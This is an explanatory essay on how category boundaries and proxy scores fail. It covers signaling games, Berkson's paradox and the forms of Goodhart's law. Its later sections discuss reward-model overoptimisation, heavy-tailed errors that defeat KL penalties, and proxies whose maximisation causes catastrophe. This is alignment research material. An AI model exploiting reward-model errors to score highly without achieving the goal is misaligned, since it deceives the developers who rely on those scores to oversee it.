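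He illustrates this with a gamble. At midnight someone tosses a coin, and tails ends the game. After heads, a machine wins $100 if its switch is off. If the switch is on, it wins $110 unless a die lands on six. Suppose the machine pays a dollar before midnight to turn the switch on, and after heads pays another dollar to turn it off again. It has then spent two dollars to leave the switch where it began, so it can't be consistently pursuing money. To find out what it does pursue, one would have to change the game and watch what the machine does. Davis proposes using the same method to study people who send labels.

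He therefore asks what purpose an irregular boundary might serve. The engineer who sorts blue eggs from red cubes owns a share of the firm that supplies them. The factory pays the firm $2 per blue egg and $1 per red cube. It counts them using the labels the engineer's system sends, not the metal it recovers, so the firm earns more if the system labels some red cubes as blue eggs.

Davis scores each set of categories by its squared error minus the firm's revenue in cents, so a lower score is better. The natural categories have an error of 1.38 and a score of −142.62, which implies revenue of $1.44 per object. The irregular categories have an error of 4.12 and a score of −151.57, which implies that revenue rises to about $1.56 per object.

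The irregular categories win only because the score counts one cent of revenue as much as one unit of squared error, a choice of units that Davis himself jokes about. If he had counted revenue in dollars, the natural categories would have won, with −0.06 against about 2.56. So the example doesn't show how much accuracy a person should give up for money or anything else, but it does show that the best boundary moves once another aim has enough weight. If revenue were all that mattered, the system would call everything a blue egg. Davis regards the compromises between pure accuracy and pure revenue as partly deceptive.

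Few people would defend this engineer, but much of what is wrong with the scheme comes from its secrecy. The factory's workers believe the labels are there to help them find vanadium, whereas Alexander's diplomat negotiates a border openly.

### Gold bars, silver bars and an open announcement

In Davis's next example, the deception is no longer secret. A seller delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars, with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. The buyer can't examine the metal until later, but lies are so common in this market that a third of the bars sold as gold turn out to be silver. The buyer expects this, and is disappointed but not surprised to discover the fraud.

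In a second version, the seller uses "gold bars" to mean gold bars plus any silver bars with odd serial numbers, and the buyer knows this. The receipt is therefore true in the seller's vocabulary. Half of the silver bars have odd numbers, so the 60 "gold bars" again include 20 made of silver. The receipt, the metal and the buyer's expectations are the same as before. Davis concludes that reserving the right to lie about some share of cases is functionally the same as adopting a category that misclassifies the same share.

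One might object that an openly announced boundary deceives nobody, because the buyer knows what the seller means and can correctly infer that a "gold" bar has a two-in-three chance of being gold. Davis replies that if knowing the odds makes the redefinition honest, it also makes lying honest in any market where buyers have learned how often sellers lie.

This reply works for a buyer who sees only the receipt, but not for one who can also read the serial numbers. Suppose half of the gold bars have odd numbers. Under the announced rule, a "gold" bar with an even number is certainly gold, while one with an odd number is gold half the time. If the seller lies at random, the buyer learns nothing from the numbers. A buyer who knows the rule can recover some of the missing information and catch a seller who breaks it.

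It also matters who has heard the announcement. The buyer's insurer might read "60 gold bars" and know nothing about serial numbers. Davis accepts new senses of old words as long as speakers make clear which sense they mean, but he objects when someone redefines a word to borrow the meaning it already has. For example, a man who longs to be funny could define "funny" to include his own jokes. The new definition would cheer him up only if he still had the old meaning in mind, and it would make him less likely to practise his delivery.

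### When speaker and listener want different things

In "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel consider a sender who knows a value and a receiver who must act on it. Sending a message doesn't directly affect how well either of them does, and the receiver can't check what the sender says. Crawford and Sobel show that if the two want different actions, the sender can't credibly report the exact value, but can sometimes report which of a few ranges it falls in.

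Their standard example can be recast as a reference letter. A teacher knows a student's competence, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. An employer wants to give the student a job whose difficulty matches that competence, while the teacher wants the job to be 5 points harder. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the job's difficulty and the difficulty they want.

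If the employer believed exact numbers, a teacher whose student deserved 60 would write 65. An employer who expected this would subtract 5, so the teacher would write 70. Each correction would lead to more inflation, so no exact scale would stay credible.

Two words can, however. Suppose the teacher calls students "fair" below some cutoff c and "strong" above it. The employer's best guess is the middle of each range, c/2 for "fair" and (c + 100)/2 for "strong". For the cutoff to hold, a teacher whose student is exactly at c must be indifferent between the two words. Her preferred job, c + 5, must therefore lie halfway between the two on offer:

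c + 5 = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 100)/2] = c/2 + 25

The cutoff between "fair" and "strong" is 40, and a student described as "fair" gets a job at 20, while one described as "strong" gets a job at 70. A teacher whose student is at 30 wants the student to get a job at 35. "Fair" leads to a job 15 points too low and "strong" to one 35 points too high, so she writes "fair". She is honest because the words are so coarse that the only exaggeration available is too big.

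With more words, the same condition applies at every cutoff, so each range is wider than the one below it by four times the difference in interests, here 20 points. At most three ranges fit, with cutoffs at about 13 and 47, because with four the extra widths of 20, 40 and 60 would add up to 120, more than the 100 points available. If the teacher wanted a job 25 or more points too hard, not even two ranges would fit, and the employer would learn nothing from her letters.

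The three words keep about 81% of the variance in competence. If the teacher and employer wanted the same thing, they could use equal thirds and keep 89%, or exchange exact numbers. The teacher doesn't gain from her bias. The employer knows how she uses the words, so students get jobs at the right level on average, and the lost detail hurts her as much as him. She would do better if she could commit to reporting the exact number.

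Everyone in this model understands the words, so "deception" seems the wrong name for what happens. But the model supports Davis's broader claim that conflicting interests cause information to be lost even when everyone knows where the boundaries are.

People may use coarse words even when their interests don't conflict, though. *Ambiguity is Kinda Good Sometimes* (O'Connor, 2015) shows that some ambiguity is optimal even for people with the same interests if signals take effort. If words divide the teacher's scale into equal ranges, a second word would reduce the expected squared error by 625, a third by about 116 and a fourth by about 41. If the effort of learning and using each extra word counted as 100 units of error, the best vocabulary would have three words.

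### Lines that people share

People with the same interests may also choose a boundary because they need to agree on one. Suppose a bank and a court both have to decide who is mature enough to sign a contract. If they judge people individually, each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, so they disagree on 18% of people. If both use the age of 18 instead, each might be right only 80% of the time, but they never disagree. For every 100 people, the age rule adds 20 errors between the two institutions and removes 18 disagreements. The rule is therefore better if a disagreement is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an error.

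Once everyone draws the line at 18, "adult" becomes an excellent predictor of how banks and courts will treat someone. It would work equally well if everyone had settled on 19. In *Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds*, the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett similarly describes the evolution of a simple language that lets its users coordinate and predict successfully. Its categories may look like natural kinds to those users, but they may be purely conventional.

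Davis argues that national borders have nothing in common with category boundaries except that one can draw both on a diagram. The United States' purchase of Alaska changed who gives orders to the police there, but relabeling a red cube doesn't change the cube, which still wears down the processing machine's drill bits. The argument works well for cubes but less well for "adult", because moving the legal age changes what banks and courts do. National borders are also more useful for prediction than Davis allows. Someone who hears that a town is in Alaska can guess its currency, its laws and probably its language.

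Institutions can also make a category seem more natural than it is. Brewer calls some social classifications *regulatory kinds*, which support predictions because many institutions keep using them, not because of a shared underlying cause. His main example is race, which appears in hospital forms, censuses and risk models even though its meaning varies between them. Brewer's argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how much of a category's predictive power comes from institutions. If he is right, a category's predictive success is not enough to show that it tracks a pre-existing cluster.

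### Butterflies, robot ducks and job titles

A boundary can also fail because something has changed to fall on the side that benefits it. In *Batesian mimicry*, a harmless butterfly evolves the wing markings of a toxic one, so predators avoid it. The butterflies in the predator's category form one compact cluster when compared only by their wings, but two clusters when toxicity is included.

Davis points out that if the toxic species changed its markings, natural selection would push the mimic to follow. The toxic species would not follow a change in the mimic, because it would benefit from a clearer warning. The mimic has its markings because predators mistake it for the toxic species. This is a form of gaming that arises through evolution, and Davis calls it deceptive in a functional sense, which doesn't require the butterfly to intend anything.

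The predator can know the odds and still lose meals to mimicry. Suppose a bird gains 2 units from eating a harmless butterfly and loses 10 from eating a toxic one. It should avoid the markings until mimics make up more than 10/12, or about 83%, of the butterflies that carry them. Below that share, avoidance is the bird's best choice, but it still misses harmless butterflies that a reliable marking would have let it eat. The buyer who expects a third of "gold" bars to be silver is in a similar position.

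Whether a label misleads can depend on what the listener wants to predict. Davis imagines a park where an inventor tests robots that look and behave like ducks. Someone who only wants to watch them can call them all ducks, because the predictions that matter to that person will come true. The label would mislead someone who wants to know what happens to the bread they are fed, since the robots store it and dump it later.

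Job titles are harder to classify. Davis describes a factory worker whose boss promotes him to "Vice President of Sorting", with the same tasks, pay and authority as before. The title is misleading as a description of the job, but it is also a feature of the job, because it will be on his business cards. Suppose that two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, while one-third have high pay and an impressive one. An applicant can then infer the level of pay from the title with certainty, which amounts to 0.92 bits of information. If half of the low-paid jobs get impressive titles, the title provides only 0.25 bits. Individual workers may benefit when they next apply for a job, but everyone who reads a title learns less from it.

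### Whether words do anything besides predict

The word "meat" is the hardest case for Davis's view. If restaurants count plant-based substitutes as meat by default, customers who want beef have to ask for it. Some won't care enough to ask, or will be too shy, so fewer animals will suffer. Farmers have the opposite incentive. In the late nineteenth century, dairy farmers pushed for laws requiring manufacturers to dye margarine pink so that nobody would mistake it for butter.

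Davis says that his mathematics can't settle a dispute over which features matter more, such as taste or texture in meat. But some advocates might want to count even a poor substitute as meat because doing so would spare animals. Davis concedes that, given the stakes, he can't prove this decision wrong. He insists only that it will make their predictions worse, and that they can't choose by how much. Brigandt gives such aims a more regular role in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, where he argues that philosophers have to study any kind together with the human aims behind it, including ethical, political and environmental ones.

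People on both sides can agree that moving a boundary reduces accuracy and still disagree about whether a word has any legitimate function that could justify the loss. When critics pressed Davis on this, he asked for an example of something a category does besides predict. He expected any answer to turn out to be prediction, coordination, deception of oneself or others, or a self-fulfilling prophecy, and said his thesis would need more thought if it was none of these. His critics replied that coordination was already an exception. The age of majority suggests that they are right, because prediction can't explain why a society should choose 18 over 19. O'Connor never treated prediction as the final test, holding instead that the function of a word is to help people act successfully.

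Accepting that boundaries can have other functions does not excuse the engineer, whose boundary makes money only as long as the factory doesn't know about it. A legal age, by contrast, works better the more people know exactly where it is. The new meaning of "meat" falls somewhere in between. If every customer understood it, those who wanted beef would ask for beef, and the animals would benefit only from the customers who didn't mind either way or didn't like to ask.

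## Theorems on selecting by an imperfect proxy

People use categories and scores to choose as well as to predict. A university uses marks to decide which students to fund, and a basketball scout may use height to pick players. How good the choices are depends on how strict the chooser is and on how the discrepancies between the proxy and the underlying quantity are distributed. For many distributions, one can calculate exactly how good the choices are.

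### The tallest player and the best player

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) begins with a pattern from sport. NBA players average about 6 feet 7 inches, but thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. The fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the best of their time. A hidden trade-off might explain some of this, since a very tall man may be less agile. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common but doubts they could explain a pattern that appears almost everywhere.

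His more general explanation is geometric. It applies when the proxy (x) and the goal (y) follow a joint normal distribution, with each measured in standard deviations from its average. On a plot of y against x, points of equal density then form ovals with the equation x² − 2rxy + y² = k, where r is the correlation. An oval has no corner at the top right, so no case on it has both the highest proxy and the highest goal. At the oval's rightmost point the curve is vertical, which happens only where y = rx. If r is 0.9 and the oval reaches 3 on the proxy, the case at that edge has a goal of 2.7. By symmetry, the case at the top has a goal of 3 and a proxy of 2.7.

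Lewis also draws the two variables as arrows and measures their relation by the cosine of the angle between them. He calls this cosine R-squared, the share of variance explained, but it is the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and people four standard deviations above average on the proxy would average two standard deviations above on the goal. An R-squared of 0.5 means a correlation of about 0.71, and the same people would average 2.8 above.

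Lewis also gives a toy model that uses people instead of ovals. Wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. If ten people are at +4 standard deviations on intelligence, Lewis estimates that around 500 are at +3. The most conscientious of the ten averages about +1.5, and the most conscientious of the 500 about +3.0, so the richest person totals about 5.5 in the smaller group and 6.0 in the larger. Lewis's estimate of 500 is a little high, since a normal curve has only about 330 people at +3 for every ten at +4, but the richest person in the larger group would still have the higher total, at about 5.9.

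Readers of the original post of *Why the tails come apart* added two mathematical results. With two candidates, the chance that the one with the higher proxy also has the higher goal is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between proxy and goal. This is 86% when r is 0.9. As the pool grows, the chance that the same candidate ranks first on both falls towards zero for any correlation below 1. Another reader pointed out that correlations can instead strengthen at the extremes, as in financial markets, where sectors that move more or less separately in ordinary times tend to crash together. An oval scatter plot therefore doesn't describe every pair of correlated variables.

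A scout still has reason to consider height. Some shorter man is probably better than the tallest one, but the scout doesn't know which, and Lewis would bet on a man of 6 feet 11 inches over one of 6 feet 4.

### What a correlation of 0.9 delivers

Suppose a chooser takes the top 1% by a proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.9. The cutoff is 2.33 standard deviations above average, where the bell curve has a height of 0.0267. Dividing that height by the share chosen, 0.01, gives the average proxy value of those chosen, 2.67 standard deviations above average. Their average on the goal is 0.9 times that, or 2.40. Choosing on the goal itself would have given 2.67, so choosing by the proxy achieves 90% of the possible gain.

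As in the exam class, the proxy is much worse at ranking the chosen cases. Its variance among them is about 0.097, down from 1 among all cases. The goal's variance among them is 0.81 × 0.097 plus the 0.19 that the proxy does not explain, or about 0.268. The correlation within the group is therefore 0.9 × √(0.097/0.268), or about 0.54.

| Share chosen | Average goal, choosing by proxy | Average goal, choosing by goal | Correlation among those chosen |
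|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 1.58 | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 2.40 | 2.67 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 3.03 | 3.37 | 0.47 |

A candidate can get a high proxy score from an excellent goal value and an ordinary discrepancy, or from a good goal value and a very favorable discrepancy. Among the top 1% by proxy score, goal value and discrepancy therefore have a correlation of about −0.75, although they are unrelated in the whole population. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It makes the ranking of the selected candidates unreliable, but it doesn't make them bad choices.

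El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a formula for how the correlation between proxy and goal weakens under selection when both are normally distributed, but it holds only in the limit of extreme selection. When the overall correlation is 0.9, the formula gives a correlation of 0.91 within the top 1%, but the exact figure is 0.54. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation weakens, but the average value of the goal among the selected items keeps rising without limit.

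### Four mechanisms

Selection by a noisy measure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *regressional*, is one of the four mechanisms they distinguish. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, illustrates it with a team that drafts players on height alone, and describes it as the easiest kind to beat. A scout who knows how height correlates with ability can shrink each estimate towards the average, as the donor did with last year's marks. Shrinking corrects the scout's expectations, but it doesn't change the ranking of the candidates if the scout knows only their heights.

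The *extremal* mechanism operates when selection reaches cases unlike those used to establish the correlation. Suppose skill rises by one point for every centimetre of height up to 210 cm and falls by two points for every centimetre beyond. A scout who has measured only men below 210 cm will see a perfect straight line and predict that a man of 225 cm will be 15 points better than one of 210 cm. The taller man will actually be 30 points worse. Shrinking the estimate can't correct this, because the scout has no data on men above 210 cm.

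The *causal* mechanism occurs when someone changes the proxy and expects the goal to change with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative.

The factory that sorts blue eggs from red cubes shows how a category can predict a property well but be a poor means of changing it. An object with the top score for blueness has a 96% chance of containing vanadium. If a worker paints randomly chosen objects that shade of blue, only 48% of them will contain vanadium, because 48% of all objects are eggs and painting an object doesn't change whether it is an egg. In Davis's model, colour, shape and metal all depend on the category, and none affects the others. To get more vanadium, the factory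 would need more eggs to arrive on the belt.

Many useful categories probably work this way. A diagnosis can predict a fever, a rash and a long absence from work, but lowering the fever won't shorten the absence if the infection causes both. A doctor who wants to change an outcome needs to know which features cause which, and accurate predictions from the label can't show that.

In the *adversarial* mechanism, someone else has an interest in the score. A player who knows that scouts want height might wear thick insoles on measuring day. A discount based on earlier measurements will then be too small, as with the bursary announced in advance.

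The last two mechanisms overlap. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) derives an exact formula for how people's reports shift once they know how someone will score them. The paper classes this result as a quantitative instance of the causal mechanism, though the shift also resembles gaming. It also treats the scoring rule as something to design. If the designer can make the rule steep enough, approvals match the ideal yes-or-no cutoff exactly. With a gentler rule, applicants near the cutoff get approval only some of the time.

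### Discrepancies with heavy tails

Of these mechanisms, the noisy measure has the most developed mathematics. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a *weak* form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy further stops helping the goal, from a *strong* form, in which it harms the goal. When the discrepancy between proxy and goal is independent of the goal, which form appears depends largely on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution.

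Suppose the goal is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution. For a correlation of 0.9, the average discrepancy has to be 14 points, and each extra 9.7 points makes a discrepancy half as likely. With a bar at 110, a candidate with a goal of 90 needs a discrepancy of at least 20 points, and one with a goal of 80.3 needs at least 29.7, which is half as likely. Raising the bar by 9.7 points halves both chances, so the mix of candidates who clear it stays the same. Once the bar is above 100, raising it further doesn't change the distribution of the goal among the candidates selected.

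El-Mhamdi and Hoang's printed constants put this plateau in the wrong place. A variable distributed uniformly from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√12. If ε is the standard deviation of the discrepancies divided by that of the goal, the exponential rate should therefore be √12/ε, but their Theorem 1 gives 1/(ε√12). At a correlation of 0.9, the printed rate implies that selection stops helping at the top 75%, where the goal averages 55. With the correct rate, selection keeps helping until the top 14%, where the goal averages 86.

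A power-law discrepancy has a much heavier tail. Suppose its density falls as 1/x⁴, so the chance of exceeding a large value falls to an eighth when that value doubles. With the same goal and the same correlation of 0.9, every candidate gets at least 16 points of luck, and the average is 24. The average goal of those selected is then as follows.

| Share chosen | By the goal itself | Exponential discrepancy | Power-law discrepancy |
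|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 73 | 74 |
| 10% | 95 | 86 | 89 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 86 | 77 |
| 0.1% | 99.95 | 86 | 65 |

The two proxies correlate equally with the goal, and a university that funds half its candidates would see little difference between them. With the power law, the best share to select is about 12%. Selecting a smaller share gives worse results, and as the share approaches zero, the chosen candidates become no better than ones picked at random.

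Among candidates above the bar, the correlation between score and goal even turns negative, so higher scorers tend to be worse on the goal. With this power law, a discrepancy known to exceed some value averages one and a half times that value. If the bar is 300, a candidate with a goal value of 100 needs a discrepancy of at least 200. Those who clear the bar have an average discrepancy of 300, and so an average score of 400. A candidate with a goal value of 0 needs a discrepancy of at least 300, and those who clear the bar average 450 for both discrepancy and score.

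El-Mhamdi and Hoang use results of this kind to suggest a rule of thumb that the selected share should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation in the whole population. The smallest share would be about the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule assumes an independent discrepancy with a heavier tail than the goal's, and it comes from an approximation for small discrepancies that leaves out constants. Even when the tail assumptions hold, the rule can be far too cautious. In the power-law example, the top 49% average about 74, which is less than the average for the top 1%. In the normal case, stricter selection never starts to harm the goal. The rule is more useful as a warning that a high correlation is not enough to justify extreme selection than as a guide to where to stop.

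Heavy tails in the goal are harmless or even helpful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top cases rises towards 1. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme goal. When the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the harm can appear only under very strict selection. In one of their examples, with a correlation very close to 1, it appears only at around the top one in four million.

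A high overall correlation doesn't rule out an early failure, though. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, about 61,100, has a goal score of only 986, while the highest goal score of any version is about 56,500. They don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show heavy-tailed discrepancies arising from a feedback loop without being built in.

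### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Assuming that the discrepancy is independent of the goal is convenient but often wrong. An easy exam, for example, might overstate the ability of weak students more than that of strong ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal's value is lower. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the average goal value of the selected cases then falls without limit.

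*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal. The effect is benign if the correlation among the top cases fades but the average goal still approaches its maximum, as in the normal case with a correlation of 0.9. It is weak if the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the average goal approaches its minimum. The independent power-law example, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called strong, is weak by these definitions because the average goal returns to 50 rather than 0.

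For normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the effect stays benign when the goal and the discrepancy are dependent, provided that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. If a is the variance of the goal, b that of the discrepancy and c their covariance, the average goal among cases whose proxy exceeds a high bar m is roughly m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). In the exam class, where a is 100 and b is 25, each point of marks above the average corresponds to 0.80 points of competence if competence and discrepancy are independent. This falls to 0.71 if stronger students tend to be luckier, with a correlation of 0.5 between competence and discrepancy, and rises to 1 if weaker students do, with a correlation of −0.5.

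A university that admits a fixed share of candidates does better when luck favours the strong. The average competence of those it admits depends on the correlation between marks and competence, which is 0.95 when luck favours the strong and 0.87 when it favours the weak. The top 1% by marks are about 25 points above average in competence in the first case and 23 in the second. The earlier figures could give the opposite impression because they compare groups above the same bar, and the spread of marks differs between the two cases.

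Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example needs the same caution. In it, the goal is small when the discrepancy is large, and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed. The average goal among those chosen falls to zero as the bar rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, but a given bar also admits fewer cases then. In their model, far enough out, the average goal of those chosen is about equal to the share chosen, whatever the shape of the tail. If the goal averages 1 in the whole population, it averages about a millionth in the top one in a million. So the dependence between goal and discrepancy ruins selection here, and a lighter tail doesn't make it worse for someone who selects a fixed share.

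### Limiting the drift from a starting policy

Someone who wants to avoid extreme cases could try to stay close to ordinary ones. Developers do this when they train a language model to earn high scores from a *reward model*, which has learned from human judgements to score outputs. Because the scores are imperfect, the developers also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting *policy*, the probabilities it gave each output before this training. They measure the change by *KL divergence*, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, averaged across the outputs the new policy produces, and is zero when the policy has not changed.

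Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely when the errors have heavy tails. Suppose that under the starting policy an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so errors above 100 occur once in a million outputs. A system that produced them 5% of the time would raise its average score by at least about 5 points, for a drift of about 0.49. Producing errors above 10,000 once in 2,000 outputs would raise the score as much, for a drift of about 0.01. With errors above a million, the drift would be about 0.00014. Larger errors are rarer under the starting policy, which increases the drift required to produce them at any given rate, but the same gain requires fewer of them. With a heavy tail, the second effect is stronger, so the total drift falls.

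This is not possible under a normal distribution, where raising the average by five standard deviations requires a drift of at least 12.5. If the goal has a light tail, a tiny drift can hardly change its average. A policy can therefore earn an enormous score while staying almost identical to the starting policy and achieving almost none of the goal.

If the goal and error are independent and have light tails, weakening the penalty lets the average goal grow without limit. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Since the score is the goal plus the error, this factor is the product of one factor for the goal and one for the error. Because the goal and error are independent, the goal's factor raises the average goal regardless of the error. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for selecting outputs that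 score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average goal returns to its starting value if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, and grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential. The exponential plateau lies on the boundary between these two cases.

Errors that average zero are not enough to guarantee the good result. Kwa and colleagues consider a normally distributed goal whose error averages zero everywhere but has a standard deviation of 2 when the goal is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Nearly all very high scores come from cases with errors, so the average goal among high scorers can't exceed 1 in the limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it is 1, because cases with a goal just below 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. With either limit, selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving the goal,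 even though every error has a light tail.

To see which situation is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They sampled tens of thousands of token sequences and also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though the medium model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The best sequence found by the search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would cause a drift of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A different search might find something worse. A light tail also doesn't rule out overoptimisation. Other researchers had already measured it with small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors that depend on the goal.

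They also show only that a policy with a huge score and little drift exists when errors have heavy tails. Training need not find it. Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the problem as they state it. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives a bound for rewards between −C and C. If the outcomes that a checking system reports have a KL divergence of at most ε from the true ones, the average reward overstates the truth by at most C√(2ε), which is 0.14 when C is 1 and ε is 0.01. The bound assumes that the checker stays this accurate on whatever the trained system produces, which is hard to guarantee because training may lead to exactly the outputs on which the checker is wrong. Limiting the reward can also distort the goal. For example, if a trading system's reward stops falling once losses reach a fixed amount, the system has no incentive to avoid larger losses.

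### A good proxy that still permits disaster

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine whether a sufficiently strict test of the proxy could rule out disaster. They imagine researchers who check an agent's values against human ones before letting it optimise the world. A proxy is *catastrophic* if optimising it without limit takes human value to its lowest possible level.

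The simplest example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and they rate the fourth 0 because it makes two trains crash. An agent might agree on the first three but rate the crash at 1, so it will choose the crash even though it disagrees with people about only a quarter of the settings. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a test would have to rule out even a single disagreement among them. The test can be more lenient if people rate many settings as perfect, because a proxy that selects a crash must then misjudge all of those settings too.

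Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, no limit above zero on the disagreement between a proxy and the true values guarantees that maximizing the proxy avoids the worst state. However small the limit, a proxy can satisfy it by matching the true values everywhere except in a very thin spike at the worst state, which makes that state the proxy's maximum.

They also consider a proxy that includes everything people care about but weights those things differently. Suppose people value 2a + b, the agent values a + 2b, and the possible combinations of a and b fill the quarter-circle where a² + b² is at most 1. The best point for people is worth 2.24 to them, and the agent's choice is worth 1.79, or 80% as much. An agent that cared overwhelmingly about b could do worse, leaving people with a value of nearly 1, about 45% of the best value. Complete catastrophe requires an unusual set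 of possibilities, one containing a point that, compared with any other, is neither better on every attribute nor worse on every attribute.

Cross and colleagues stress that they haven't shown such proxies to be likely, and that the spike in their proof is unnatural. The spike's danger also depends on unlimited optimisation. If it covers one state in a million, someone who picks at random from the top 1% has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on it. They recommend studying *quantilisers*, systems that choose this way instead of looking for the maximum. In the power-law example above, picking at random from the top 12% would give an average goal of 89, while taking the highest scorer out of a million would give little more than 50.

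*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar recommendation through information theory. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless the proxy is specified with an astronomical number of bits. But for any number of bits, there is a proxy that improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. Like the rule of thumb for shares, it supports stopping early but doesn't specify where to stop in a particular case.

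### Choosing by a pass label

A label such as "pass" limits selection in a simpler way, because it doesn't distinguish among the people who pass. Suppose an employer wants the most competent person available, competence is normally distributed, and "pass" correctly marks everyone at least one standard deviation above the average. The bell curve has a height of 0.242 at that cutoff, and 15.9% of people are above it, so passers average 0.242/0.159, or about 1.53, standard deviations above the average.

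If the employer sees only the label, the best strategy is to pick a passer at random. A larger pool makes it more likely that somebody passes, but once somebody has, extra candidates don't help.

| Size of pool | Random passer, if there is one | Best on the quantity itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1.53 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.53 | 4.86 |

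Although the label in this example has no errors, a noisy score would be better for a large pool. With 1,000 candidates, if the score's correlation with competence were 0.9, the employer's hire would have an average competence of 2.92. A correlation of 0.47 would do about as well as the label. With ten candidates, the score would need a correlation of about 0.78 to match the label.

An employer who must use a single label can move the cutoff. For a pool of 1,000, the best cutoff is about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Three or four people would usually pass, with a 3% chance that no one would, and the employer's choice would average 2.91, almost as good as with the score that has a correlation of 0.9. The same label would be nearly useless for a pool of ten, because anyone would pass only about once in 29 times.

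A strict label is also much more sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a clerk wrongly records a pass for 1% of those who failed. With the cutoff at 1, about 5% of recorded passes are false, and the average competence of people with a "pass" falls only from 1.53 to 1.43. With the cutoff at 2.7, so few people actually pass that about three-quarters of recorded passes are false, and the average falls from 3.01 to 0.77.

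## Arguments about concepts applied far from the cases that taught them

The theorems on selection assume a definite goal, such as competence, that a proxy can match or fail to match. People may not have settled what the goal is for a word like "happiness". Scott Alexander argued in his 2018 Slate Star Codex essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* that people can use the same word for years without discovering that they mean different things by it.

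He starts from Lewis's point that whatever ranks highest on one measure rarely ranks highest on another, even when the two correlate. "Strength" covers grip strength, arm strength and much else. These measures usually go together, so it makes sense to say that Mike Tyson is stronger than an 80-year-old woman. If someone compares Tyson with another very strong man, the only true answer may be that Tyson has stronger arms and a weaker grip.

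"Happiness" similarly combines how highly people rate their lives, how often they feel good and how meaningful they find what they do. Alexander imagines a child learning the word. Her father points out a millionaire with a loving family and calls him happy, and her mother calls a prisoner in chronic pain sad. Both examples fit a concept based on life ratings as well as one based on pleasant feelings. If someone later asks her who is happier, a Finn who rates his life highly but feels little positive emotion or a Costa Rican who rates his life low but feels a lot of it, she will have an opinion, though nothing her parents taught her determines it.

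Two people who learned from the same examples may therefore score countries' happiness differently. In Alexander's illustration, one gives Finland 5 and Costa Rica 4, while the other gives Costa Rica 5 and Finland 4.5. Both are sure that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. He suggests that they may never notice the difference if they agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness.

Some of his readers proposed using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measures that captures the most variation. Others replied that this can't show which measure matters more. The result also depends on units, since scoring positive emotion out of 100 instead of out of 1 would multiply its variance by 10,000 and let it dominate. Putting two positively correlated measures on a common scale first gives them equal weight, but the two people disagree about how to weight them.

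### Rankings of happy countries

Alexander's pair of countries, Finland and Costa Rica, no longer illustrates the point well. The World Happiness Report asks people to rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). In its latest rankings, reported in *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), Finland comes first with 7.764 and Costa Rica fourth with 7.439. Costa Rica was 23rd in 2023, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026 complex global picture of social media and happiness* (2026). The gap between the two countries is now about 5% of the gap between Finland and Afghanistan, which comes last.

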